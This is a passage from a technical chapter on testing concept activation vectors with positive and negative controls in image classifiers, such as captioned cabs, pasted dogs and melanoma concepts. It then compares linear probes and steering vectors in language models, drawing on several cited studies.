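Registering a procedure in advance stops analysts from picking a convenient score, but the registered score can still be wrong. Since nobody knows what a network that grades retinal images depends on, researchers test concept activation vectors on networks they have set up so that the answer is known.

In a positive control, the network relies on a concept that the researchers chose, and a sound method should find it. In a negative control, the network can't have learned to rely on the concept, so the method should not find it. Shuffling the training labels or replacing the trained weights with random numbers gives a negative control for every concept. In an intervention, researchers add a concept to an input or remove it, then compare the network's outputs. They also need interventions to confirm that a control network behaves as intended.

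### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran a positive control when they introduced TCAV. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers to make four versions of the training data. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In the other three, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced some of the correct captions. They trained one network on each version, and each network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

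The researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption. They also made a CAV for the picture from each class's images, and one for the caption from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's score. This agreement between score and accuracy is encouraging, but the researchers judged it from a chart of two classes and four networks and reported no measure of it.

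Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on them. Suppose a picture of a cab adds 5 to the cab logit, the word "cab" adds another 5, and the other logits are zero. The network then classifies every cab correctly without its caption, even though the caption affects the logit as much as the picture does. Printing "cucumber" under a cab would show whether the picture or the caption has more influence.

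The researchers also showed saliency maps from two of the noise levels to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

### Dogs in a bamboo forest

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019), the latter also the lead author of the original TCAV paper, ran a larger test in which the correct answers were more certain. They cut 10 kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them into 10 kinds of scene, making 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairs. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then confirmed which part of the image each network used by removing the object or the scene.

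| Test images | Accuracy, object network | Accuracy, scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so each network needs its own part of the image but not the other. A good method should therefore rate objects as much more important to the object network than to the other network. Yang and Kim measured this difference for TCAV and several saliency methods and found that it was largest for TCAV.

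They then varied how much a concept mattered. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, pasting a dog into every bamboo forest image. The first network's training data had dogs in no other scene, the second's had them in one other scene, and so on until the tenth's had them in all ten scenes, so a dog revealed less and less about the scene. TCAV scores for "dog" tracked the drop in accuracy on bamboo forests without dogs more closely than any saliency method did.

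The test was coarse because the networks fell into two groups. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six scenes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. A method that only distinguished these two groups would have a correlation of 0.97 with the loss of accuracy.

The "dog" CAV may also partly represent the edges of a pasted object, because the positive examples contained a pasted dog and the negatives were scenes with nothing pasted into them. Using scenes with pasted backpacks as negatives would separate the dog from the pasted edges. Yang and Kim say that success on their images does not guarantee correct results on natural ones, but that a method that fails this easy test will probably fail harder ones.

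*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a worse result for a different use of CAVs, as part of a simple surrogate model fitted to the classifier. As a planted shortcut became more common, the classifier relied less on the real concepts, so their measured importance should have fallen. On CelebA, the measured importance instead had a correlation of −0.84 with the classifier's accuracy on clean images, whereas a correct method would give a strong positive correlation. Much of this may come from a single extreme case, because the measured importance rose sharply when the shortcut reached its maximum rate.

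### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these experiments the researchers knew which concept to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know this.

They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. For the hands, the task was to sort children into five age groups by bone development. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They measured each network's reliance on the signal by intervention:

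spurious score = share of images that move into the marked class when the signal is added

Only images that the network had previously assigned to another class were counted. Networks with a score above 0.85 served as positive controls, and networks whose score stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class served as negative controls.

When the researchers tested the right concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Weak reliance can't explain the miss, because the blur networks had passed the same reliance threshold of 0.85. TCAV gave no false positives for networks that didn't rely on the signals, whereas saliency maps often highlighted a tag that the network didn't use.

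The researchers imitated a user who does not suspect a shortcut by comparing only the scores of ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, between networks with and without one. They found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the scores were the same, since there were only six such concepts for the hands. Still, there is little reason to expect a difference, because TCAV tests each concept separately and the score for "wrist" need not change when a network also relies on a tag.

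A method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

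| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that people rejected the faulty network only when they had both TCAV and a warning. The median rating of 2 in the table fits this conclusion. However, among participants with TCAV, the median was one point lower for the faulty network than for the other network, with or without the warning. The warning therefore seems to have made these participants stricter about both networks rather than better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

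Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see that evidence. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. On simple drawn shapes, with explanations from a concept method other than TCAV, the classifier was right 71–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still right 58–65% of the time on images without the planted signal. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut, so the result doesn't help a user who has never thought of that shortcut.

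### Sixteen classifiers that detect one feature each

Tags and stripes are crude compared with the features a dermatologist looks for. Rahman and colleagues built positive controls for real clinical concepts in their audit of melanoma classifiers. They used three architectures (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer) and seven concepts from a checklist for skin lesions.

Each control was a network trained to tell images with a high value of one concept from images with a low value. The images were paired so that the two groups had the same diagnoses and nearly the same values for the other six concepts. The groups differed by 2.1 to 4.2 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.16 in any other. The four suitable concepts were pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures. Each concept had three ResNet-50 controls and one vision transformer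 control, for a total of 16.

The researchers compared TCAV with an intervention. They had trained a diffusion model to generate images of skin lesions from seven concept values. They raised one value from 0 to 1, kept the others and the starting noise fixed, and recorded how the classifier's logit changed. They also tried a regression that predicts the logit from concept scores on real images.

The TCAV tests used 20 CAVs per concept at each of two layers. A control passed if, in at least six of eight combinations of layer, concept pool and test images, its target had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from the average for random CAVs. The tests also included Captum's version of TCAV with its default settings.

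| Method | Controls recovered | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |

The last column is the average rank correlation between the concept results of two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds.

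TCAV recovered 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls and none of the four vision transformer controls. The way the researchers averaged the activations may explain the difference. A vision transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, plus one for an extra position, and it usually computes its output from the extra position alone. After the last block, the patches can no longer affect the output, but they dominate an average over all positions. The CAV would then describe numbers that the network no longer uses. Four of the eight combinations used that block, which is enough to fail a control. Computing the CAV from the extra position would test this explanation.

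The convolutional networks had the familiar problem that every run at their last layer scores exactly 0 or 1. Captum's scores were 0 or 1 in 95.8% of cases. Rahman and colleagues also used classifier weights and say that pattern CAVs may behave differently. Their result therefore counts only against these versions of TCAV at these layers.

The diffusion audit also has weaknesses. Raising the pigmentation value changed other concepts too, and a second concept model measured a larger rise in blue-whitish veil (7.2 standard deviations) than in pigmentation (3.2). The researchers had also used the same labels to steer the generator and define the controls, so they built 12 more controls with labels from the second model, covering three of the four concepts. The audit recovered all 12, but the researchers didn't run TCAV on them. In the melanoma classifiers, the melanoma logit rose when the audit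 raised pigmentation in all 15 networks trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. A later analysis of six of these networks attributed only 3–18% of the effect to the veil.

### When the control is at fault

The 16 controls were Rahman and colleagues' second attempt. They had first trained a control to separate the quarter of images with the highest values for blue-whitish veil from the quarter with the lowest. TCAV passed, but the audit failed to recover the veil.

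The control was faulty. Hardly any image in the collection shows a veil, and the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels. The network had apparently learned to detect vessels and other accompanying features, and the audit found this too, with an effect of 4.9 logits for vessels and 1.2 for the veil. TCAV appeared to recover the veil because its concept pictures came from the same labels and so showed the same accompanying features.

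A control can therefore lead researchers to reject a correct method or accept a faulty one. They can detect this problem by comparing the groups on every other labelled concept, preferably with labels from a second source.

### What a failed control does to a null result

Suppose an analyst uses the same version of TCAV to test a vision transformer that detects melanoma, and gets no significant score for pigmentation. This is little evidence that the network ignores pigmentation, because the method also failed to find it in a vision transformer that had learned only pigmentation.

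We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence from the null result is. We assume a 50% prior probability that the network uses the concept, and that the method wrongly flags 5% of unused concepts.

| Share of used concepts that the method finds | Chance that the network uses the concept, after a null result |
|---|---|
| 92%, as in the ResNet-50 controls | 8% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 5% | 50% |

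In the last row, the analyst learns nothing from the test. Four misses in four vision transformers are reason enough not to report that the network ignores pigmentation, but they don't prove that the method is this poor. A method that finds half of all used concepts would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

Passing the control doesn't make every null result convincing either. A control network depends on its concept for the whole task, whereas a melanoma classifier may give pigmentation a small weight among many features. The 92% is therefore probably too high for the networks analysts study.

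### Shuffled labels and random weights

A failed negative control casts doubt on positive findings. Rahman and colleagues trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, which left no real relation to learn. Its largest TCAV effect, measured as the distance from the average score of random CAVs, was still 83% of the typical largest effect in classifiers trained on the real labels.

With a sign count, a nearly constant output can score as high as a strongly varying one. The logits of the network with shuffled labels hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on real images, against 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. The diffusion audit looked far better at first, with a ratio of 2%, but only because it measured changes in logits. Its ratio rose to 47% after the researchers divided each effect by the spread of the network's logits.

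Testing one such network is not enough. Yang and Kim recount that Adebayo and other colleagues used randomised weights in 2018 to test saliency maps, and that some methods gave visually identical maps before and after randomisation. For TCAV, random weights in the last layer would have the same effect as the boat pictures in the significance test. A concept with a steady CAV would, by chance, score 1 in every run or 0 in every run, and so pass the t-test. It would take many random networks to show that the direction is arbitrary.

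Rahman and colleagues later trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels and ran the audit on all 18. Four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors under the rule used for the positive controls. When they instead measured how far the target's effect exceeded the next largest effect, relative to the spread of the logits, the real controls for blood vessels and pigment network scored clearly higher than all 18. They ran TCAV on only one of the 18, so TCAV's false positive rate remains unknown.

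A negative control can also target a single concept. Rane and colleagues took the network that had learned to rely on the edge of a microscope lens and measured the importance of a timestamp, which had appeared in no training image. They varied the test sets so that timestamps appeared with the lens edge increasingly often, up to a correlation of 0.95. The timestamp's share of total concept importance should have stayed near zero. With ordinary CAVs, it fluctuated between 0.5% and 11% across test sets, and with a CAV computed from covariances, it stayed at about 9%. Their method, ICON, kept it below 1%. The true effect of a timestamp may not be exactly zero, but it can't depend on how often timestamps and lens edges appear together in the test images.

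### A car detector that has never seen a car

All of these tests check the final score. The CAV itself can also be tested, and most analysts do this by measuring its classifier's accuracy. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that this accuracy guarantees little.

They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, and proceeded as follows for each concept, here "car":

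1. Train an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with cars and 50 without.
2. Run it on further pictures without cars and collect 50 that it wrongly flags.
3. Train a second classifier with these 50 false alarms as its positive examples.
4. Test both classifiers on new pictures with and without cars.

The ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on average. The second set, which had no examples of the concept, reached 74%. They must have relied on things that appear alongside the objects, such as roads, or things that resemble the objects. An analyst who saw only the 74% would have no reason to suspect this.

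The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which the researchers take as a sign that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on the same cues. The similarity is weaker evidence than the 74% figure because both classifiers used the same negative examples. The calculation with three means showed that shared negatives alone can produce a similarity of 0.5 between unrelated concepts. The researchers also used the first vector to choose the pictures in the second set of positives.

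Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of alignment, meaning how well a CAV captures the intended concept. The first is accuracy after replacing the background of each test picture with a random one. The second, the segmentation score, is the share of the total positive contribution to the classifier's output that comes from positions inside the outlined object. The table shows both for 50 positive and 50 negative training pictures.

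| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Pattern CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Classifier weights, same at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on object outlines, same at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The standard vectors did little better than guessing on new backgrounds. Vectors trained to match the objects' outlines did best there, though they were much less accurate on ordinary pictures. Giving a channel the same weight at every position helped both kinds. Pattern CAVs did worst on new backgrounds, as expected of a method that picks up every difference between the two sets.

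The drop in accuracy may overstate the problem. Pictures with replaced backgrounds look unnatural and could shift all activations in one direction, making a threshold set on ordinary pictures unsuitable. Accuracy would then fall to 50% even if the vector still ranked cars above other things. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would show whether the ranking survived. The segmentation score also needs a baseline, because an object that fills 16% of the picture would score 16% if contributions were spread evenly.

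The third measure, augmentation robustness, checks how little the vector responds when a picture changes but the concept doesn't, for instance when the picture is flipped:

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / |Δz|

Here Δz is the change in activation and v has length one. A perfect score is 1, but a random v scores about 0.997 because it is nearly at right angles to any Δz in the layer's roughly 100,000 dimensions. The ordinary classifier's vector scored 0.989 for flips. This measure is useful only for a vector already shown to detect the concept.

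The same researchers ran a positive control that required no planting. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 117 dog breeds, so a network trained on it should respond to a "dog" direction. TCAV scores were about 0.7 for the breeds and near 0.5 for most other classes, whichever way the researchers computed the vector. But at several late layers, the dog classes didn't stand out. An analyst can run this check on an existing network before choosing a layer.

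### Clear answers and subtle concepts

A planted concept gives a clear answer only if a network must use it to be accurate. The FunnyBirds images nearly meet this condition, but the Elements images don't, since a network could recognise striped triangles perfectly with or without using red. The safest course is to measure every control network's reliance on the concept by changing the input, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Even for the matched melanoma controls, we know what each network was trained to detect but not how it detects it. A network trained to detect pigmentation might respond to the overall darkness of the image.

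The concepts with the clearest known answers also tend to be the easiest. A printed tag, for example, looks the same in every image, and the analyst can reproduce it exactly in the concept set. Blur and pigmentation were harder, and pigmentation was the only concept that TCAV missed in a ResNet-50 control.

| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pictures | A concept that can't be read from the layer | A vector that detects accompanying features |
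| New backgrounds or object outlines | A vector that detects the surroundings | A second concept on the object itself; a concept the network doesn't use |
| Positive control with a planted signal | A method, layer or estimator that misses strong reliance | Poor pictures of the real concept; weak or subtle reliance |
| Positive control with a matched clinical concept | The same, for realistic concepts | Errors shared by the control's labels and the concept pictures |
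| Negative control for one concept | False positives from concepts that occur together | Concepts that the method overlooks |
| Many networks with shuffled labels or random weights | Scores that arise without any learning | Overlap between concepts in the trained network |
| Adding or removing the concept in the input | A wrong conclusion about this network | Side effects of the edit; shortcuts nobody thought to test |

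Planted concepts can also show how much a network must rely on a concept before a method detects it. An analyst could train a series of networks in which the concept predicts the class in 55%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the training images, measure each network's reliance by intervention, and record the weakest reliance that TCAV still detects. If TCAV then finds no reliance on a similar concept in the real network, any reliance is probably below that level. The series has to use the same architecture, layer and number of concept images as the real analysis, with several training runs at each percentage.

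## Probes and steering directions in language models

Researchers who study language models rarely compute TCAV scores, but they use the same kind of vector for probing and steering. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model generates text, for example to make the text more polite. Like a CAV, both come from contrasting two sets of examples. A probe's weights are a filter CAV, and the most common steering vector is a difference of means, which is a pattern CAV.

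Probes and steering vectors differ from concept activation vectors mainly in how people test them. People test a probe by how well it predicts the labels of new texts, and a steering vector by how it changes the model's output. Unlike TCAV, neither test counts the signs of gradients, so a result can't jump to 0 or 1 merely because the layers above are linear.

Text also makes it easier to match the examples. In contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, every question x appears twice, once with an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and once with an answer y⁻ that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activation a:

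v = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

a_new = a + αv

Whatever the question itself adds to the activation is largely the same in both versions, so it cancels.

### Ordinary CAVs in two text models

Wenkmann and Garreau tested CAVs on text, using a film-review classifier built on the small language model BERT and the text generator SmolLM2. The table gives the variance of the CAVs in the later of two BERT layers, calculated from the fitted curves.

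| Method | 10 random negatives | 300 random negatives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.33 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.31 | 49% |

The three methods ranked in the same order in BERT and ResNet-50, so the pattern isn't limited to images. With a support vector machine and 300 negatives, the TCAV score in the later BERT layer still had a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a change of one standard deviation could lower a score of 0.7 to about 0.5.

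These experiments varied only the random negatives and did not involve steering. The evidence for most other failures comes from probes and steering vectors. In the next table, "direct" means researchers varied the choice in a language model and measured what changed. "Indirect" means the failure would explain a result that could also have other causes.

| Failure | Evidence in language models | Open question |
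|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the example set | Direct | How far vectors from independent collections differ |
| Dependence on the contrast | Indirect | What happens if only the negatives change |
| Correlated concepts | Direct for the side effect, indirect for its cause | Which feature of the examples is responsible |
| Filter versus mean difference | Direct | Why the gap varies so much between concepts |
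| Layer choice | Direct for strength, none for contradictory signs | Whether vectors for one concept push in opposite directions at neighbouring layers |
| Sampling noise | Direct | How much retraining the language model matters |
| Significance | Direct, mainly for one behaviour | Whether the result holds for other behaviours |

### The wording of the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, presenting the same training questions in seven formats. Some formats ended with the answer, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and others combined these. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet the vectors from all seven formats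 steered about equally well on average.

This is possible because the later layers may hardly respond to the parts where the vectors differ. In the earlier notation, c + k₁ and c + k₂ can be nearly at right angles and still have the same effect if the output depends on c but not on k₁ or k₂. The choice of format then matters little for steering but a lot for interpreting the vector.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that many steering vectors still worked when researchers changed the prompts, but that vectors for several concepts failed under reasonable rewording. It also found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not on the model.

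Truth probes give an older example of a narrow training set. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones often failed on negated statements. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation encodes plus or minus t for whether the statement is true, and plus or minus p for whether it would be true without its "not".

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
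|---|---|---|
| True | t + p | t − p |
| False | −t − p | −t + p |

Suppose true and false affirmative statements have activations t + p and −(t + p), while true and false negated statements have activations t − p and −(t − p). A difference of means computed from the affirmative statements points along t + p. A true negated statement then scores |t|² − |p|², and a false one scores the negative of that. The probe can't separate them if t and p are equally long, and it gets every negated statement wrong if p is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels p. Bürger and colleagues found a structure much like this in language models and built a truth probe that accounts for negation.

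Evidence about the negative examples is only indirect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) computed a direction for "unknown" by contrasting questions the model never answered correctly with questions it did answer correctly. The three models tested had declined to answer 68–92% of the questions in the first group. The vector therefore mainly separates declining from answering correctly, and a vector computed from wrong answers alone might be quite different. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used the same negatives for many concepts. Shared negatives can make unrelated vectors similar, but the paper did not test whether this happened.

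### What paired prompts leave in

Paired prompts remove much of the confounding found in image sets, because two copies of a question can differ in a single word, whereas photographs of a striped and a plain object usually differ in many ways besides the stripes. The changed word can still introduce its own bias.

Suppose the desired answer is "Yes" in a share q of the pairs and "No" in the rest. Let c be the shift caused by the behaviour and u the shift caused by "Yes" as opposed to "No", so that each pair's difference is c + u or c − u. The average is

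v = c + (2q − 1)u

With q = 0.8, the vector is c + 0.6u. Suppose a step along c raises the desired answer's lead over the other answer by 1, and a step along u raises the lead of "Yes" over "No" by 3. Steering then changes the desired answer's lead by 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 when that answer is "Yes", and by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 when it is "No". The average change is positive, even though steering reduces the desired answer's lead on every "No" question. Tan and colleagues found that spurious biases can contribute substantially to how well steering works on each input. Balancing the answers, so that q = 0.5, removes this particular bias.

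Balancing is harder if the unwanted feature is part of every pair. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied vectors meant to make models less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with a mistaken user. If the desired answer always contradicts the user, the pairs don't separate correcting mistakes from opposing the user. The researchers therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested two models and scored each model's answers in two ways.

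Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as expected from a vector that makes the model contradict people. If only mistaken users had been tested, steering would have appeared to work in all four combinations.

Three human raters then judged the models' written answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without a clear loss when the user was right. This looks like factual correction, although both automatic scores had suggested opposition. In Qwen3-14B, the gain was under 2 points and not significant. The side effect does appear in the automatic scores, but what a researcher concludes about the vector depends on which output they measure.

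### Prediction, steering and use

An accurate probe, a successful steering vector and a direction the model relies on are three separate findings. Suppose an activation has three numbers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the output, which measures how strongly the model tends to write praise, equals a₁ + a₂.

| Number | On ordinary text | Predicts sentiment | Steers the output | Used for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
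| a₁ | High for positive text, low for negative text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a₂ | Always zero | No | Yes | No |
| a₃ | Copy of a₁ | Yes | No | No |

A probe could read sentiment perfectly from a₃, even though a₃ has no effect on the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information potentially "epiphenomenal", meaning it is present in the activations but not causally connected to the output. Steering along a₂ works well, but a₂ is always zero on ordinary text, so it can't be how the model represents sentiment.

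To test whether the model uses a number, the researcher has to remove the information it carries. If a₁ were fixed at its average value, the output would no longer follow the text's sentiment, while fixing a₂ or a₃ would not change the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to trained models. They found a direction with a probe, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

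Researchers had earlier worried that a probe might do well by memorising words. If "table" is nearly always a noun, a probe that recognises the word can label it without any information about grammar. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same kind of probe learns to predict a random label assigned to each word. A probe that gets 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones probably owes much of its accuracy to recognising words. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. But a control task doesn't involve the layers above the probe, so a highly selective probe could still be reading a₃.

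In real models, too, one of the three findings can hold without the others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned collection. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much they influenced the model, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

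| Features removed | Outputs that flipped |
|---|---|
| Shared by the probe and the model | Up to 27% |
| Important only to the probe | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's own output. Some of the features the probe used did have a large effect on the model's behaviour, but neither the probe's accuracy nor its weights could show which ones.

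*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe could read the truth with perfect accuracy from a model that, after training, never answered a "rival" truthfully. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations, at up to 8.6% of their typical length, still produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. This is weaker evidence against steering than it seems, because a small shift towards the truth would still leave the count at zero. Larger steps could also have an effect.

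### The best detector is often a weak steering vector

The clearest parallel with image classifiers is the gap between filters and mean differences, which Sadeghi and Becker measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used the ridge formula from the discussion of classifier weights and raised the penalty step by step, moving the direction from a filter to the difference of means. At each step, they tested the direction as both a probe and a steering vector. Because stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

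| | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steering effect of the best probe, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 99–111% |
| Gain of the best intermediate direction over the mean difference | At most 9.6% | 27–56% |

The best probes had AUCs of 0.96–0.98. The mean-difference vectors had AUCs of only 0.60–0.89 but steered truthfulness much better. It is therefore plausible that tuning the penalty for accuracy could produce a vector with the wrong sign, as in the invented example, although the real probes mostly lost steering strength rather than reversing direction.

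Sentiment was an apparent exception, where the best probe steered as well as the mean difference and an intermediate direction did better than both. The researchers had computed those vectors from one kind of text and steered on another. When they used the same kind of text for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six combinations of model and concept.

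In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that probes and differences of means detected concepts almost equally well but differed in how well they steered the model. Their detection AUCs were 0.940 and 0.942. As steering vectors, they scored 0.098 and 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2 that measures whether the text shows the concept, stays fluent and follows the instruction.

Mean differences worked well for detection in one study and poorly in the other, which may be because the studies used different texts and read them differently. Wu and colleagues took the highest value over all the words in a text, while Sadeghi and Becker used the activation at the last word.

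*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) helps explain why probes steer weakly. The paper identified the directions at each layer that most affect later computation, then trained probes restricted to those directions. The restricted probes steered much better, often about as well as a difference of means, and still detected the concepts nearly as well as ordinary probes. Ordinary probes therefore seem to put much of their weight on directions that are useful for prediction but have little effect on later layers.

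### Changing the layer or the model

Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at ten depths in each model. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was. The gap between detecting and steering is therefore not specific to one layer. However, whether an intermediate direction beats the mean difference depends on the layer.

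These results concern the strength of steering, not the contradiction that Nicolson and colleagues found, where a concept counts towards a class at one layer and against it at the next. A comparable test would compute a separate vector for one behaviour at every layer, steer with each vector at a strength that produces the same level of side effects, and compare the signs of their effects on the behaviour. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy does not replace this test, for the same reason that choosing a vector by accuracy does not.

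These experiments also did not involve retraining a language model from new starting weights, which Jennah and colleagues did with their heart networks. The nearest comparison is between different models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using neutral text, and used the maps to transfer the directions. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

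This comparison favours probes, because AUCs near 1 hardly fall even when the two groups move noticeably closer together. Measured by the distance between the groups, the probes kept 65–79% and were ahead in nine of the 12 cases. Some of the loss in steering may also arise because the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

### Enough examples and still the wrong effect

Computing a stable steering vector from paired prompts takes fewer examples than the noise in ordinary CAVs suggests. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviours tested, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

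Those samples came from the same 500 pairs used to compute the vector they are compared with, which inflates the similarity. If the noise is independent from pair to pair, a similarity of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies only about 0.76 between two vectors from separate sets of 100. These two vectors would still be far closer to each other than the ADE20k and Pascal vectors are, but a vector from 100 pairs is only approximate.

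A stable vector can still have inconsistent effects. Braun and colleagues computed each steering vector from 250 pairs and measured how much steering changed the desired answer's lead over the alternative. Steering reduced that lead on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The share of questions that steering moves in the intended direction resembles a TCAV score, but is measured with a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. If a third of questions move the wrong way, this corresponds to a score of about 0.67. For the worst behaviour the score is 0.5, which is chance level. Collecting more pairs won't fix this, because most of the variation is between questions rather than between samples of pairs.

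Two measurements can help researchers predict whether steering will work. Steering worked better for behaviours where the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and for those where positive and negative examples separated clearly along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that separation was strongly correlated with steerability even after controlling for layer and dataset. In a synthetic experiment with a known correct direction, better separation also went with a more accurate vector.

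Both measurements take little computation, but they can miss a flaw shared across the dataset. In the "Yes" and "No" example, if every desired answer were "Yes", the differences would be very consistent and the separation excellent. The vector would be c + u, and much of its effect would come from making the model say "Yes".

### When random directions work too

A common control for steering is to add a random direction of the same length. Luo and colleagues made this control stricter by matching each direction's side effect on unrelated text. They then compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of random direction. The vector raised the average score by 4.23. The significance threshold was p < 0.01 after correction for three tests.

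| Random directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Draws that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Same pairs, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The vector passed the first two tests and failed the third, though it would have passed all three at the usual 5% threshold. Completely random directions produced 26.5% of its effect on average, possibly because almost any disturbance weakens a strong preference for the wrong answer. Disturbance alone does not explain the vector's effect, however, because reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90.

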